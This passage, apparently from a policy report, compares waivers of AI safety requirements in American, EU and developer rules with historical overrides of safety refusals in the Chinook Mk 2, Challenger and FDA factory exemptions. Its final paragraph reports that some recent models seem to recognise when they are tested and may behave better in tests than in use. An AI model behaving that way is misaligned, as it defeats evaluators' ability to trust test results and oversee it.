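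Written reasons are useful because they can expose a lazy or mistaken refusal. The drone memo also limits interim approvals to systems whose tests support an assessment of low or manageable risk, and it does not authorise compromises to safety. But a reviewer who has to defend every refusal will probably approve more borderline cases.

Other safety principles need no waiver because they don't bind anyone. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. For a report published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials in charge of ten AI projects about the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for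 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

The same audit found that few people were available to object. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February, and 29 of the 64 actions in its implementation plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

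### NSPM-11 and the ban on disabling

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum, set out in full in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), governs AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It requires them to test, evaluate, validate and verify their AI systems, and contains no waiver of that duty.

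The exception in NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, but they may set up a waiver process for cases where keeping the supplier is necessary for national security. Each exception can last at most a year and requires risk mitigation and closer oversight. The agency head must personally report it in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

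An agency that obtains such an exception can keep the supplier, but it still has to test the supplier's system. "Test and evaluation arrangements" are listed as a possible reason for keeping a company under contract, for example so that the agency can finish evaluating its model, and not as a requirement that the exception removes.

The exception lets an agency keep using a system it depends on for up to a year. An agency may need months to replace a supplier it no longer wants, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and a year would have covered those 220 days. It is unclear from the memorandum whether an agency can grant a second exception when the first expires.

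A different clause matters more for developers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel "depend on for their missions", to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the clause covers the capability itself, a supplier's promise never to use an off switch may not be enough.

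Suppose a developer delivers a model to the army and later finds that it sometimes misplaces friendly troops on a map. With an ordinary customer, the developer could withdraw the model at once. OpenAI, for example, replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day. With the army, it has to report the fault and wait for the army to decide what to do. The developer can prepare a corrected version, but installing it would be a material change, which also needs approval.

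It is unclear whether the government could agree to let a developer keep an off switch, because the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" may apply only to modifying a system or also to disabling it. If they apply only to modifying, agencies must remove the off switch, but if they also apply to disabling, a developer could keep it and use it with permission. Under either interpretation, the developer could not withdraw the model on its own authority.

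Dependence on a model also triggers the clause. If a unit is only trying out the model and its old procedure still works, the developer can argue that nobody depends on the model yet. Once the unit has abandoned the old procedure, the developer can no longer argue this, so it loses its power to withdraw the model just as a serious fault in the model becomes more dangerous.

There are good reasons for the ban. A system that stops in the middle of an operation can kill people, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's network could also use the off switch. The government can still withdraw a system itself, since the memorandum requires AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the developer will often learn of a fault first, from its own tests or from other customers. A contract could oblige the agency to answer a safety notice within,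 say, 48 hours, but NSPM-11 does not require such a term.

The ban applies directly to agencies and to companies mainly through their contracts. It does not force a developer to supply a new model, because personnel cannot depend on a model they have never had. A developer with doubts about a model therefore has more reason to refuse before delivery, while it still can.

### The waiver for autonomous weapons

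The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. Some need no special review, such as human-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. The department may not formally develop or field most of the others unless three senior officials approve each step, which gives those officials a veto. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

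One sentence in the directive lets any of the four officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long the waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over. An official who wants the weapon can therefore appeal to the deputy secretary over the objections of two colleagues.

The waiver covers the senior review and does not mention the separate section on testing, so a weapon's sponsors must still test it under realistic conditions. However, the three officials verify the test results during the review before fielding. If the deputy secretary waives that review, the officials no longer have to check that the results were good enough.

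Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The department must therefore say how long it expects the waiver to last, even though its own directive does not set a period. The provision does not let Congress block the waiver, and the weapon could be in use for a month before the committees hear of it.

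The Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive even the testing that Directive 3000.09's own waiver leaves in place, because the directive is a non-statutory requirement. The Pentagon could then argue that the duty to notify doesn't apply, since it covers waivers "under" the directive and this one would be issued under the January memo. No such waiver is publicly known.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The rewrite added clarifications, a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to advise officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

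NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for a modest revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The notification law also covers "any successor directive", so a new version would not end the duty to tell Congress.

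Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the Pentagon must now also review the directive every year, the first fixed review cycle in the directive's history. Annual review could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but it also gives officials a yearly chance to delete a requirement instead of waiving it.

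The Senate committee's bill would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive either. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain. The Senate bill would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds, which could leave too few people to do the required testing.

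### Civilian agencies in the United States

The main text for civilian agencies is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on high-impact AI. Its minimum safety practices include testing before deployment, an assessment of the system's likely effects, and human oversight. It does not cover national security systems, although NSPM-11 calls for similar rules for those systems where appropriate.

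An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". To meet the first condition, for example, an agency might show that a month of further tests would leave people without flood warnings in the flood season.

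The second ground comes close to defining operational dependence, but the memorandum gives little guidance on measuring it. An agency that dismantled its manual procedure last year could probably qualify on the same terms as one that never had an alternative. The officer would have a better basis for deciding if the agency had to state how long a replacement would take and how much performance it would lose until then.

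The waiver has no fixed expiry date. The chief AI officer who grants it must track it, reassess it if the system's use changes significantly, and report it to the budget office. The agency also publishes a summary, which journalists and affected people can challenge. But chief AI officers must also promote AI in their agencies, which gives them a reason to want the system running.

Agencies can also avoid some of the minimum practices by running a pilot. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify and track it. The agency should let people choose whether to take part where possible, and should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. A pilot is a sensible way to learn about a system if the agency does end it.

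### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the narrowest exception among the public rules. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, a provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Once those rules apply, Article 46 will let a national market surveillance authority permit the use of a specific system before the assessment is complete.

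The authority needs a justified request and exceptional reasons, which may concern public security, human life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission is valid only in that country and for a limited period, during which the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

Article 46 postpones the assessment but leaves the safety standard in place. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A hospital could therefore use the article to obtain a promising system whose assessment is unfinished, but not one that failed because it misses too many strokes. The authority may have little evidence for its conclusion, since the unfinished assessment would normally supply it. For many high-risk systems, the provider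 carries out that assessment itself anyway.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission if there are exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must apply for permission during or after the use, without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This removes part of the benefit of acting first, although it cannot undo a search or an arrest.

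Article 46 also provides for outside review. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states when it grants a permission, except about sensitive police operations, and they have 15 days to object. If one of them does, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the permission was justified. If it was not, the authority must withdraw it. A national official who approves a system under local pressure therefore has to consider whether the Commission would find the approval justified.

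The article does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, because the AI Act does not apply to them. Products such as medical devices, which fall under certain other EU safety laws, follow the exceptions in those laws instead.

### Exceptions that developers write for themselves

A developer can change its own rules at any time, so a formal exception mostly affects how visible the change is. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company lower its required safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. The clause has no time limit, and OpenAI does not promise to restore the old level if the rival later strengthens its safeguards.

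The condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk may be too weak if several companies reason the same way. Suppose five developers each lower their safeguards and add 3% to the original risk. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they add 15%. The requirement to keep safeguards above the rival's does not prevent this, because it ties the minimum to whichever company is least careful.

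The clause has a reasonable basis. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm and still inconvenience legitimate users. This reasoning holds only if the two models are comparable. OpenAI decides whether they are, and no one outside the company can overrule that decision, though its board can.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. The October 2024 version already contained an exception much like OpenAI's. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act.

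Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

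Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception or break its word to continue without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it can continue without doing either if its competitors are close, and in a race they often will be. The change is at least candid, since a company misleads people if it keeps a promise on paper that it expects to abandon under pressure. But outsiders have lost a clear sign that Anthropic is continuing without adequate safeguards.

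The clauses described here come from the April 2025 and February 2026 texts. Both companies revise these documents, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a large developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### How the exceptions compare

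Only Article 46 lets an outside body end an exception it considers unjustified. The American rules rely mostly on notice, which helps if the recipient has the time and the will to act on it. Notice is still better than none. Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in the police face search more than a year after the police had lifted their restriction. Under a 30-day rule like the one for autonomous weapons, it would have learned of it in 2024.

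Under American security rules, an agency may keep a supplier whose conduct the president objects to for no more than a year at a time, yet, oddly, a waiver that puts an autonomous weapon into use without senior review can last indefinitely. The one-year limit protects the government's control over its suppliers, but no similar limit requires officials to return to a safety review that they skipped in an emergency.

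| Rule and what it sets aside | Who may grant it | Ground | How long | Who must be told | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy memo: non-statutory requirements, possibly including tests | Barrier Removal Board | None stated beyond faster experimentation and fielding | No limit stated | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| NSPM-11: termination of a supplier's contract, not safety tests | Head of the agency | Supplier is necessary for national security | Up to one year | President's science and national security advisers, within 30 days | No formal review |
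| Directive 3000.09: senior review of autonomous weapons | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | No limit stated | Congressional defence committees, within 30 days | No formal review |
| M-25-21: minimum practices for high-impact civilian AI | Agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed limit | White House budget office, and the public in summary | The same officer, who can revoke it |
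| EU AI Act, Article 46: completing the conformity assessment before use | National market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons such as public security or protection of life | Limited period while the assessment continues | European Commission and other member states | European Commission, after an objection within 15 days |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework: part of the required safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Rival released a comparable system with weaker safeguards | No limit stated | The public | OpenAI's board |
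| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0: former commitment to pause | No grant needed | Company lacks a significant lead over competitors | As long as that remains true | The public, through general risk reports | No outside body with power to reverse it |

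## What happened when safety refusals were overridden in aviation, spaceflight and medicine?

Most rules for waiving AI safety requirements are too new for anyone to know what usually happens after officials use them. Aviation, spaceflight and medicine have longer records, including public inquiries in which investigators read internal papers and questioned the officials involved.

The closest parallel to an AI case is the Chinook Mk 2 helicopter. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) put it into service in 1993 although the military's own testers could not verify the software that controlled its engines.

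### Software that nobody could verify

The RAF had flown the Chinook, a large transport helicopter, since 1980. By 1993 the manufacturer, Boeing, was rebuilding the RAF's Mk 1s as Mk 2s. In the Mk 2, a computer system called FADEC (full authority digital electronic control) regulated the flow of fuel to the engines. Pilots could not override it, and its backup channel also depended on software.

The Ministry of Defence tested new aircraft at Boscombe Down in southern England. The testers checked FADEC using static analysis, which means examining a program's code and documentation without running it. The contractor, EDS-Scicon, stopped after 17% of the code because it had already found 174 anomalies in the code and 74 in the documentation. In a memo of 30 September 1993, published in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010), Boscombe Down's superintendent of engineering systems wrote that four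 to six would have been more reasonable. He described the software's reliance on an undocumented feature of its processor as "positively dangerous". EDS-Scicon feared that a later change to the processor could make FADEC malfunction.

Running the engines for longer could not have settled whether the software was safe. All versions of FADEC together had run for less than 100,000 hours, nearly all of it on development versions, and some of the versions tested were not direct ancestors of the software in the Mk 2. The superintendent counted less than 100 hours as relevant, which he called more than five orders of magnitude too little. That implies at least 10 million hours were needed, or more than 1,100 years on a single test rig running day and night. He also doubted that any such figure could measure the risk, because software errors do not occur at random. A fault that appears only under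 one rare combination of conditions can stay hidden through any number of hours of ordinary running.

He concluded that Boscombe Down could not recommend the Mk 2 for release with this software, and he urged the ministry to consider having it rewritten. The ministry had received an earlier sign of trouble in September 1990, when analysts abandoned a study of the development version for similar reasons. That left three years to correct the software or plan to do without it.

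### Who could overrule the testers

*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) explains that Boscombe Down advised a project team in the ministry's procurement branch. The team then made its own recommendation to an official called the Controller Aircraft, who decided whether to release the aircraft to the military. After that, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff had to authorise its use by front-line squadrons. Either official could stop the Mk 2, but Boscombe Down could not, so in the terms used here it had issued a warning and did not hold a veto.

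After refusing the aircraft, Boscombe Down in effect helped to prepare for the override. Its chief superintendent wrote to the ministry in October that the refusal would "cause you a problem", particularly because going back to the Mk 1's hydro-mechanical fuel control seemed impractical. He promised to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk, and advised on when to introduce rewritten software, on the assumption that the ministry would release the existing version in some form.

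On 9 November, 40 days after the superintendent's memo, the Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release. Sir Anthony Bagnall, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, authorised service use shortly afterwards. Crews had to make extra checks before each flight and land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup channel. The aircraft could weigh no more than 18 tonnes, so that it could still land if one engine failed. These precautions came from the testers at Boscombe Down, whose conclusion the officials had overridden.

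According to Computer Weekly's *Defence minister misleads Commons over Chinook*, the ministry argued that FADEC had never caused an accident and was not critical to safety. But Boeing's hazard analysis had classed the software as safety-critical and warned of possible "catastrophic effects". The claim that FADEC had never caused an accident is also open to dispute. In 1989 a Chinook was severely damaged during a FADEC test on the ground in the United States, and campaigners regard this as proof that the system could make an engine surge uncontrollably. The ministry blamed faulty test procedures and sought compensation for them from the engine manufacturer, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

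Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which audits public spending, criticised the decision in 2000. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*, the committee was surprised that the ministry had paid for independent advice and then relied on its own judgement of what the manufacturers said. The committee was also concerned that too little had been done about the anomalies. EDS-Scicon counted 485 of them in less than a fifth of the code, well above the superintendent's total, perhaps because his memo listed only two categories.

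The interim release lasted almost five years. In October 1993 EDS-Scicon proposed a limited rewrite that would have made the software easier to verify. The ministry rejected this and instead paid part of the cost of rewriting the documentation, a job that Hansard (1997) records as finished in 1996. The full release came in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software.

### How badly did the RAF need the Mk 2?

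The RAF was short of helicopters. Boeing was returning rebuilt aircraft late, while squadrons still had commitments in Northern Ireland, Germany and the Falkland Islands. The army had moved most of its troops in Northern Ireland by air since 1988, after terrorists attacked a military bus. Philip and colleagues call the transition "fraught and to some degree chaotic".

But squadrons still flew the old version alongside the new one during the transition, and the Northern Ireland detachment used two Mk 1s until 31 May 1994. The RAF could have slowed the conversion and kept more of them. This would have had its own dangers, since a 1992 internal review had found the Mk 1 fleet unreliable, with inadequate manuals and poor control over which equipment each aircraft carried. Boscombe Down had called it impractical to keep the old fuel control, but that does not mean the RAF had no helicopters without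 FADEC. Judging the need would require knowing how many essential flights the remaining Mk 1s could have made, and at what risk.

The pressure on the testers continued after the release. According to the campaigning blog Campaign4Change, a senior RAF officer complained in a draft memo in June 1994 that Boscombe Down's stance contrasted sharply with the front line's efforts to bring the aircraft into service and did nothing for the crews' confidence. The blog supports the dead pilots' families, so it is not neutral, but the complaint is a natural one for an officer short of aircraft.

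### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 1 June 1994 Boscombe Down stopped its test flights of the Mk 2 because of an unresolved technical problem. Squadrons could still fly the aircraft within the limits of the release. The next day a Mk 2 flew into a cloud-covered hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, killing all 29 people on board. It was carrying 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community from Belfast to a conference in Scotland.

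Nobody knows why the aircraft hit the hill. It carried no flight recorder or cockpit voice recorder, and fire severely damaged much of the wreckage. Two senior RAF officers found both pilots grossly negligent, although the rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Philip and colleagues concluded that the officers had misapplied this standard, and in 2011 the government agreed that the finding should not stand.

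The evidence against an engine fault is fairly good. Investigators who took the engines apart found that both had been running at high speed at impact, with no sign of an earlier failure. The ministry inferred that FADEC could not have been a factor. The investigators were more cautious, since they could not confirm that the whole aircraft had been working properly. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook*, the Public Accounts Committee thought FADEC's faults made it very difficult to rule out a technical contribution. A later House of Lords committee paid more attention to a possible jam in the flight controls.

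The Mk 2's icing limits may have made the flight harder. Lord Jauncey, who chaired the Lords committee, said in a debate recorded in Hansard that the limits ruled out flying the whole route on instruments because of the high hills further north. The crew had therefore planned to fly low and keep the ground in sight. He attributed the limits to the difficulty of verifying the software, whereas Philip and colleagues attribute them to unfinished icing trials. Neither account establishes that the limits caused the crash, but a restriction that reduces one risk can lead an operator to take another.

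The dispute continues. In 2026 the High Court refused the families permission to challenge the government's decision not to hold a new review, because they applied too late. West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on* reports their lawyers' point that the judge did not rule on the families' evidence. Liam Fox, who accepted the 2011 review when he was defence secretary, now believes he may have been misled about the aircraft's airworthiness.

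Whether the override was justified does not depend on what caused the crash. Boscombe Down said that nobody could show that the FADEC software was safe, and this was true in November 1993 whether the pilots, the controls or the engines were at fault the following June. It did not predict that the software would bring down a helicopter. The Chinook's later safety record, which Fox praised in Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011), also does not prove that the officials were right to release it when they did, because they did not know how large a risk they were taking.

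### The night before the Challenger launch

The RAF could argue that it needed helicopters, whereas NASA could have waited for a warmer day instead of launching the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986.

Each shuttle had two booster rockets, built in segments by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal, and the forecast for the night before the launch was below freezing. That evening Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. The engineers advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), about the temperature of the coldest launch until then.

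The Marshall managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's executives then asked for time to confer privately, withdrew the recommendation and told NASA they supported a launch. The engineers still objected. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Thiokol's own executives withdrew the company's advice against launching, without NASA formally overruling it. Until then the advice had worked much like a veto, because one senior Marshall official had said during the conference that he would not launch against it. But NASA was an important customer, and it plainly disliked the advice. A reviewer's power to refuse is worth little if the reviewer's managers can withdraw the refusal under pressure from the people it is meant to restrain.

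The engineers also faced an unusual burden of proof. Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that this time they had to prove that it was not safe to launch. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose NASA would accept a 1% chance of disaster, and the available data are consistent with anything from 0.1% to 10%. The engineers cannot show either that the launch is safe or that it is unsafe, so the shuttle stays on the ground if they have to prove it safe but flies if they have to prove it unsafe.

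The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not heard of the written recommendation, the engineers' continued opposition or the recent problems with the O-rings. They also did not clearly understand that Rockwell, another contractor, thought ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. The commission judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, though it made that judgement after the disaster, when it is easy to believe that anyone would have listened.

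NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's view that lower-level managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, but neither told senior shuttle officials nor acted promptly to reduce the risk. The warnings went back years. NASA's own engineers had judged the joint's design unacceptable, but managers came to treat the problem as an acceptable flight risk, which is part of the process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

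Unlike the Chinook crash, this disaster has an established cause. The commission and the investigating agencies agreed that the seals in a joint of the right booster failed, and they found that no other part of the shuttle system contributed. The engineers had already identified the part that failed and the condition that made it dangerous.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) quotes the commission's finding that NASA might have coped with the "unrelenting pressure" of a growing number of flights if it had kept the thorough procedures of the Apollo moon programme. Instead, NASA increased the pressure and weakened its safety programme at about the same time, and by 1986 the programme was ineffective. The commission was therefore not claiming that a full schedule must lead to bad decisions.

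### Deadlines in drug reviews

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examines drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has target dates for completing its reviews of new drugs. Drugs that the FDA approved shortly before those dates had more safety problems once patients were using them than drugs it approved at other times.

FDA economists objected to the analysis, and the researchers corrected their original figures. The study is therefore better used as a reason to suspect an effect than as a measure of its size.

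Even with perfect data, such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have more problems because reviewers ran out of time and approved doubtful ones, or because drugs with confusing trial results take longer to review and may be riskier however carefully the FDA examines them. Comparing these drugs with those approved just after the deadline would help, because both groups took about equally long to review. If only the drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than usual, the deadline would be the more likely explanation.

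A short delay helps more when operators are under deadline pressure than when they depend on the system. Waiting a few days would have set back NASA's schedule, but a change in the weather would probably have removed the particular danger that worried the engineers. An FDA reviewer who needs another month can often get the missing analysis done in that time. The RAF would have gained almost nothing by waiting a few days or a month, because its software took years to fix and its squadrons would have been short of helicopters throughout.

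The remedies differ as well. Whoever set a deadline can usually move it, so an organisation can protect its reviewers by making postponement routine. Postponement does not help when the pressure comes from people needing a helicopter or a medicine. The two pressures can occur together, as they would if a drug that patients urgently needed reached its target date with a question still unresolved. It is still worth asking which pressure led to a given override.

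### Scarce drugs from banned factories

Hospitals and patients cannot do without some medicines. A person with cancer, for example, may die without a particular drug. The FDA has faced this problem with factories abroad that fail its inspections. It can ban a factory from exporting to the United States, but if the factory makes a large share of a medicine, the ban may cause a shortage.

In 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the FDA had repeatedly exempted individual drugs from its bans on factories. Its reporters reconstructed old lists of banned factories from internet archives and a data company's files, read inspection reports and interviewed more than 200 people. They found that since 2013 more than 20 factories, nearly all in India, had received exemptions covering at least 150 drugs or ingredients. The number could be higher, since the FDA said it kept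 no comprehensive list.

The drugs were already on the market, so a ban is closer to a withdrawal than to a refusal before first use. An exemption then reverses the ban for one product. The same agency makes both decisions, sometimes on the same day. In 2023 the FDA banned two Intas factories and exempted more than 50 of their products at the same time.

In 2022, inspectors at a Sun Pharma factory found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, and water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs. Staff at an Intas plant had destroyed test records, in one case by pouring acid on them. The FDA let Sun keep shipping more than a dozen drugs from its factory, including injections, which are especially dangerous if contaminated because they bypass the body's digestive defences.

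The FDA said it evaluated exemptions thoroughly and required extra quality checks before the drugs were shipped, sometimes by an independent laboratory or with outside consultants verifying the results. One former official called the remaining risk "tiny". Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of the period, defended the exemptions as practical and said the alternative might have been a completely unknown manufacturer.

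Inspectors objected that the checks relied on companies that the FDA had banned partly for unreliable or deceptive testing. The objection is strong. If a test detects 90% of bad batches but the company hides half of the failures it finds, the test stops only 45% of bad batches. An independent laboratory solves this problem if it chooses its own samples, but less fully if the company chooses them. The FDA could also have tested the drugs itself. It said it did so according to risk, but would not say which drugs it had tested or what it had found. Woodcock said testing was expensive, though she conceded that regular tests would have increased confidence.

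Nobody knows whether the exemptions harmed patients. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints in the FDA's files about exempted drugs from three of the factories, all made after the exemptions began. About 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths were reported in them. The reporters counted only complaints in which a single drug was blamed, and complaints that include exempted drugs number in the thousands overall. But a complaint does not establish that the drug caused the illness, and the FDA also received complaints about the same medicines from other manufacturers.

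The figures also don't show how many patients took the drugs. Nine deaths would be alarming among 10,000 patients with mild conditions but could easily be coincidence among ten million, many of them seriously ill. A useful study would compare the rate of complaints per prescription for each exempted drug with the rate for the same drug from factories that had passed inspection. The FDA had let the drugs in because it judged them safe enough, but Woodcock and others said it had not actively looked for such patterns, which could have proved that judgment wrong.

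### How the FDA came to need the factories

The FDA had helped create its own dependence. From the late 2000s, it granted Sun more than 250 approvals for generic drugs while its inspectors were reporting violations at the company's factories. Peter Baker, a former inspector, said such companies had grown so large that "now we can't go back". Woodcock replied that the agency had feared lawsuits if it refused new approvals because of a company's past record. It also could not force other companies to make drugs that earned them little.

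In 2010, more than 200 critical medicines were scarce, partly because the FDA's stricter enforcement had closed some production lines, and Congress blamed the agency. In response, Woodcock moved the small team that dealt with shortages closer to the top of her centre. Its staff began to take part in decisions about penalising factories, and the compliance staff who wanted a total ban sometimes lost the argument.

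It was reasonable for the FDA to take shortages into account, since a ban that leaves patients without treatment can kill them. But too few people knew about the exemptions. The FDA did not warn patients, and it told Congress only in 2024, in a footnote to a 25-page report. Margaret Hamburg, who led the agency from 2009 to 2015, knew of the practice but said she would have been disturbed to learn that it was open-ended. Woodcock thought the public did not need to know because the drugs were safe, and that the information would have caused a "frenzy". If patients had been told, some might have stopped taking a medicine they needed, but others could have asked their pharmacist for the same drug from another factory.

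The number of exemptions did fall. The FDA removes a drug's exemption when it no longer fears a shortage, and by mid-2025 Sun had five exempted drugs left and Intas had 24. Intas said that it had never shipped some of its exempted drugs because the FDA had found other suppliers. This suggests that the agency kept looking for alternatives, but also that some exemptions turned out to be unnecessary. Progress at the factories was slower. The FDA did not return to the Sun plant for two and a half years, and its inspectors then found problems again.

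After the investigation, senators asked the agency how it defines a shortage and what share of the market each exempted drug had held, according to ProPublica. Both answers would help measure how much the supply of a drug depends on one factory. A factory that makes 70% of a drug is harder to replace than one that makes 5%. An agency that recorded the market share when it granted each exemption could later show why it had done so.

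### What carries over to AI

Nobody could establish by inspection that the Chinook's FADEC software was safe, and the same is true of an AI model. But Boscombe Down knew what good software of that kind looked like and could say how far FADEC fell short. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, which no one can read as an engineer reads code. A reviewer who applied Boscombe Down's standard literally would have to refuse every such model for safety-critical work. Reviewers of AI therefore have to rely more on tests, which the superintendent thought inadequate for FADEC.

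His complaint about old versions applies to AI. Most of FADEC's running time came from software that the RAF was not going to fly, and AI developers also change models after testing them. Results from an earlier version are weak evidence about a later one unless someone has shown that the change did not affect the behaviour in question.

Once someone has found a fault, an AI system can often be corrected faster than an aircraft or a drug. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas updated software for the Chinook took years and a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. Quick correction makes it less dangerous to approve a system while some doubt remains. But this works only if the older version is still available and safe, the developer can access the system, and someone notices the fault before it has done much harm. A developer may not be able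 to change a model that the military uses without the government's approval. A fast update can also introduce a new fault, and Boscombe Down had warned that every change to the Chinook's FADEC software would require checking all of it again.

AI also spreads a fault more widely. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use 1,000 unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. About ten hospitals will have a failure in a typical year, and the others can take some of their patients. If all 1,000 use one model with a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables it everywhere, the average is still ten failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year every hospital's system fails at once and none can take another's patients. The record would also mislead a reviewer, because the shared model has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years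 without a failure.

The RAF faced a smaller version of this problem with its Chinook Mk 2 helicopters. Every Mk 2 had the same engine control system, FADEC, whose main and backup channels both depended on software. If the RAF had traced a crash to FADEC, it could have grounded the fleet, but it would have lost the use of all its Mk 2s at once.

One benefit of identical copies is that a fault one hospital finds in a model is probably present in every other hospital that uses the same version in the same way. With drugs, a good tablet from one batch is little evidence about the next. Developers can also count how often customers use a model, so they could provide the total number of uses needed to calculate a rate of reported faults. The complaints about exempted drugs lack such a total. These benefits depend on operators reporting faults and somebody comparing the reports.

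Other differences make AI harder to review. Some recent models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave better in a test than in use, which an O-ring cannot do. Many AI failures would also be harder to notice than a helicopter crash. As with a weak or contaminated pill, a patient could get worse without anyone connecting this with the system that misread a scan.

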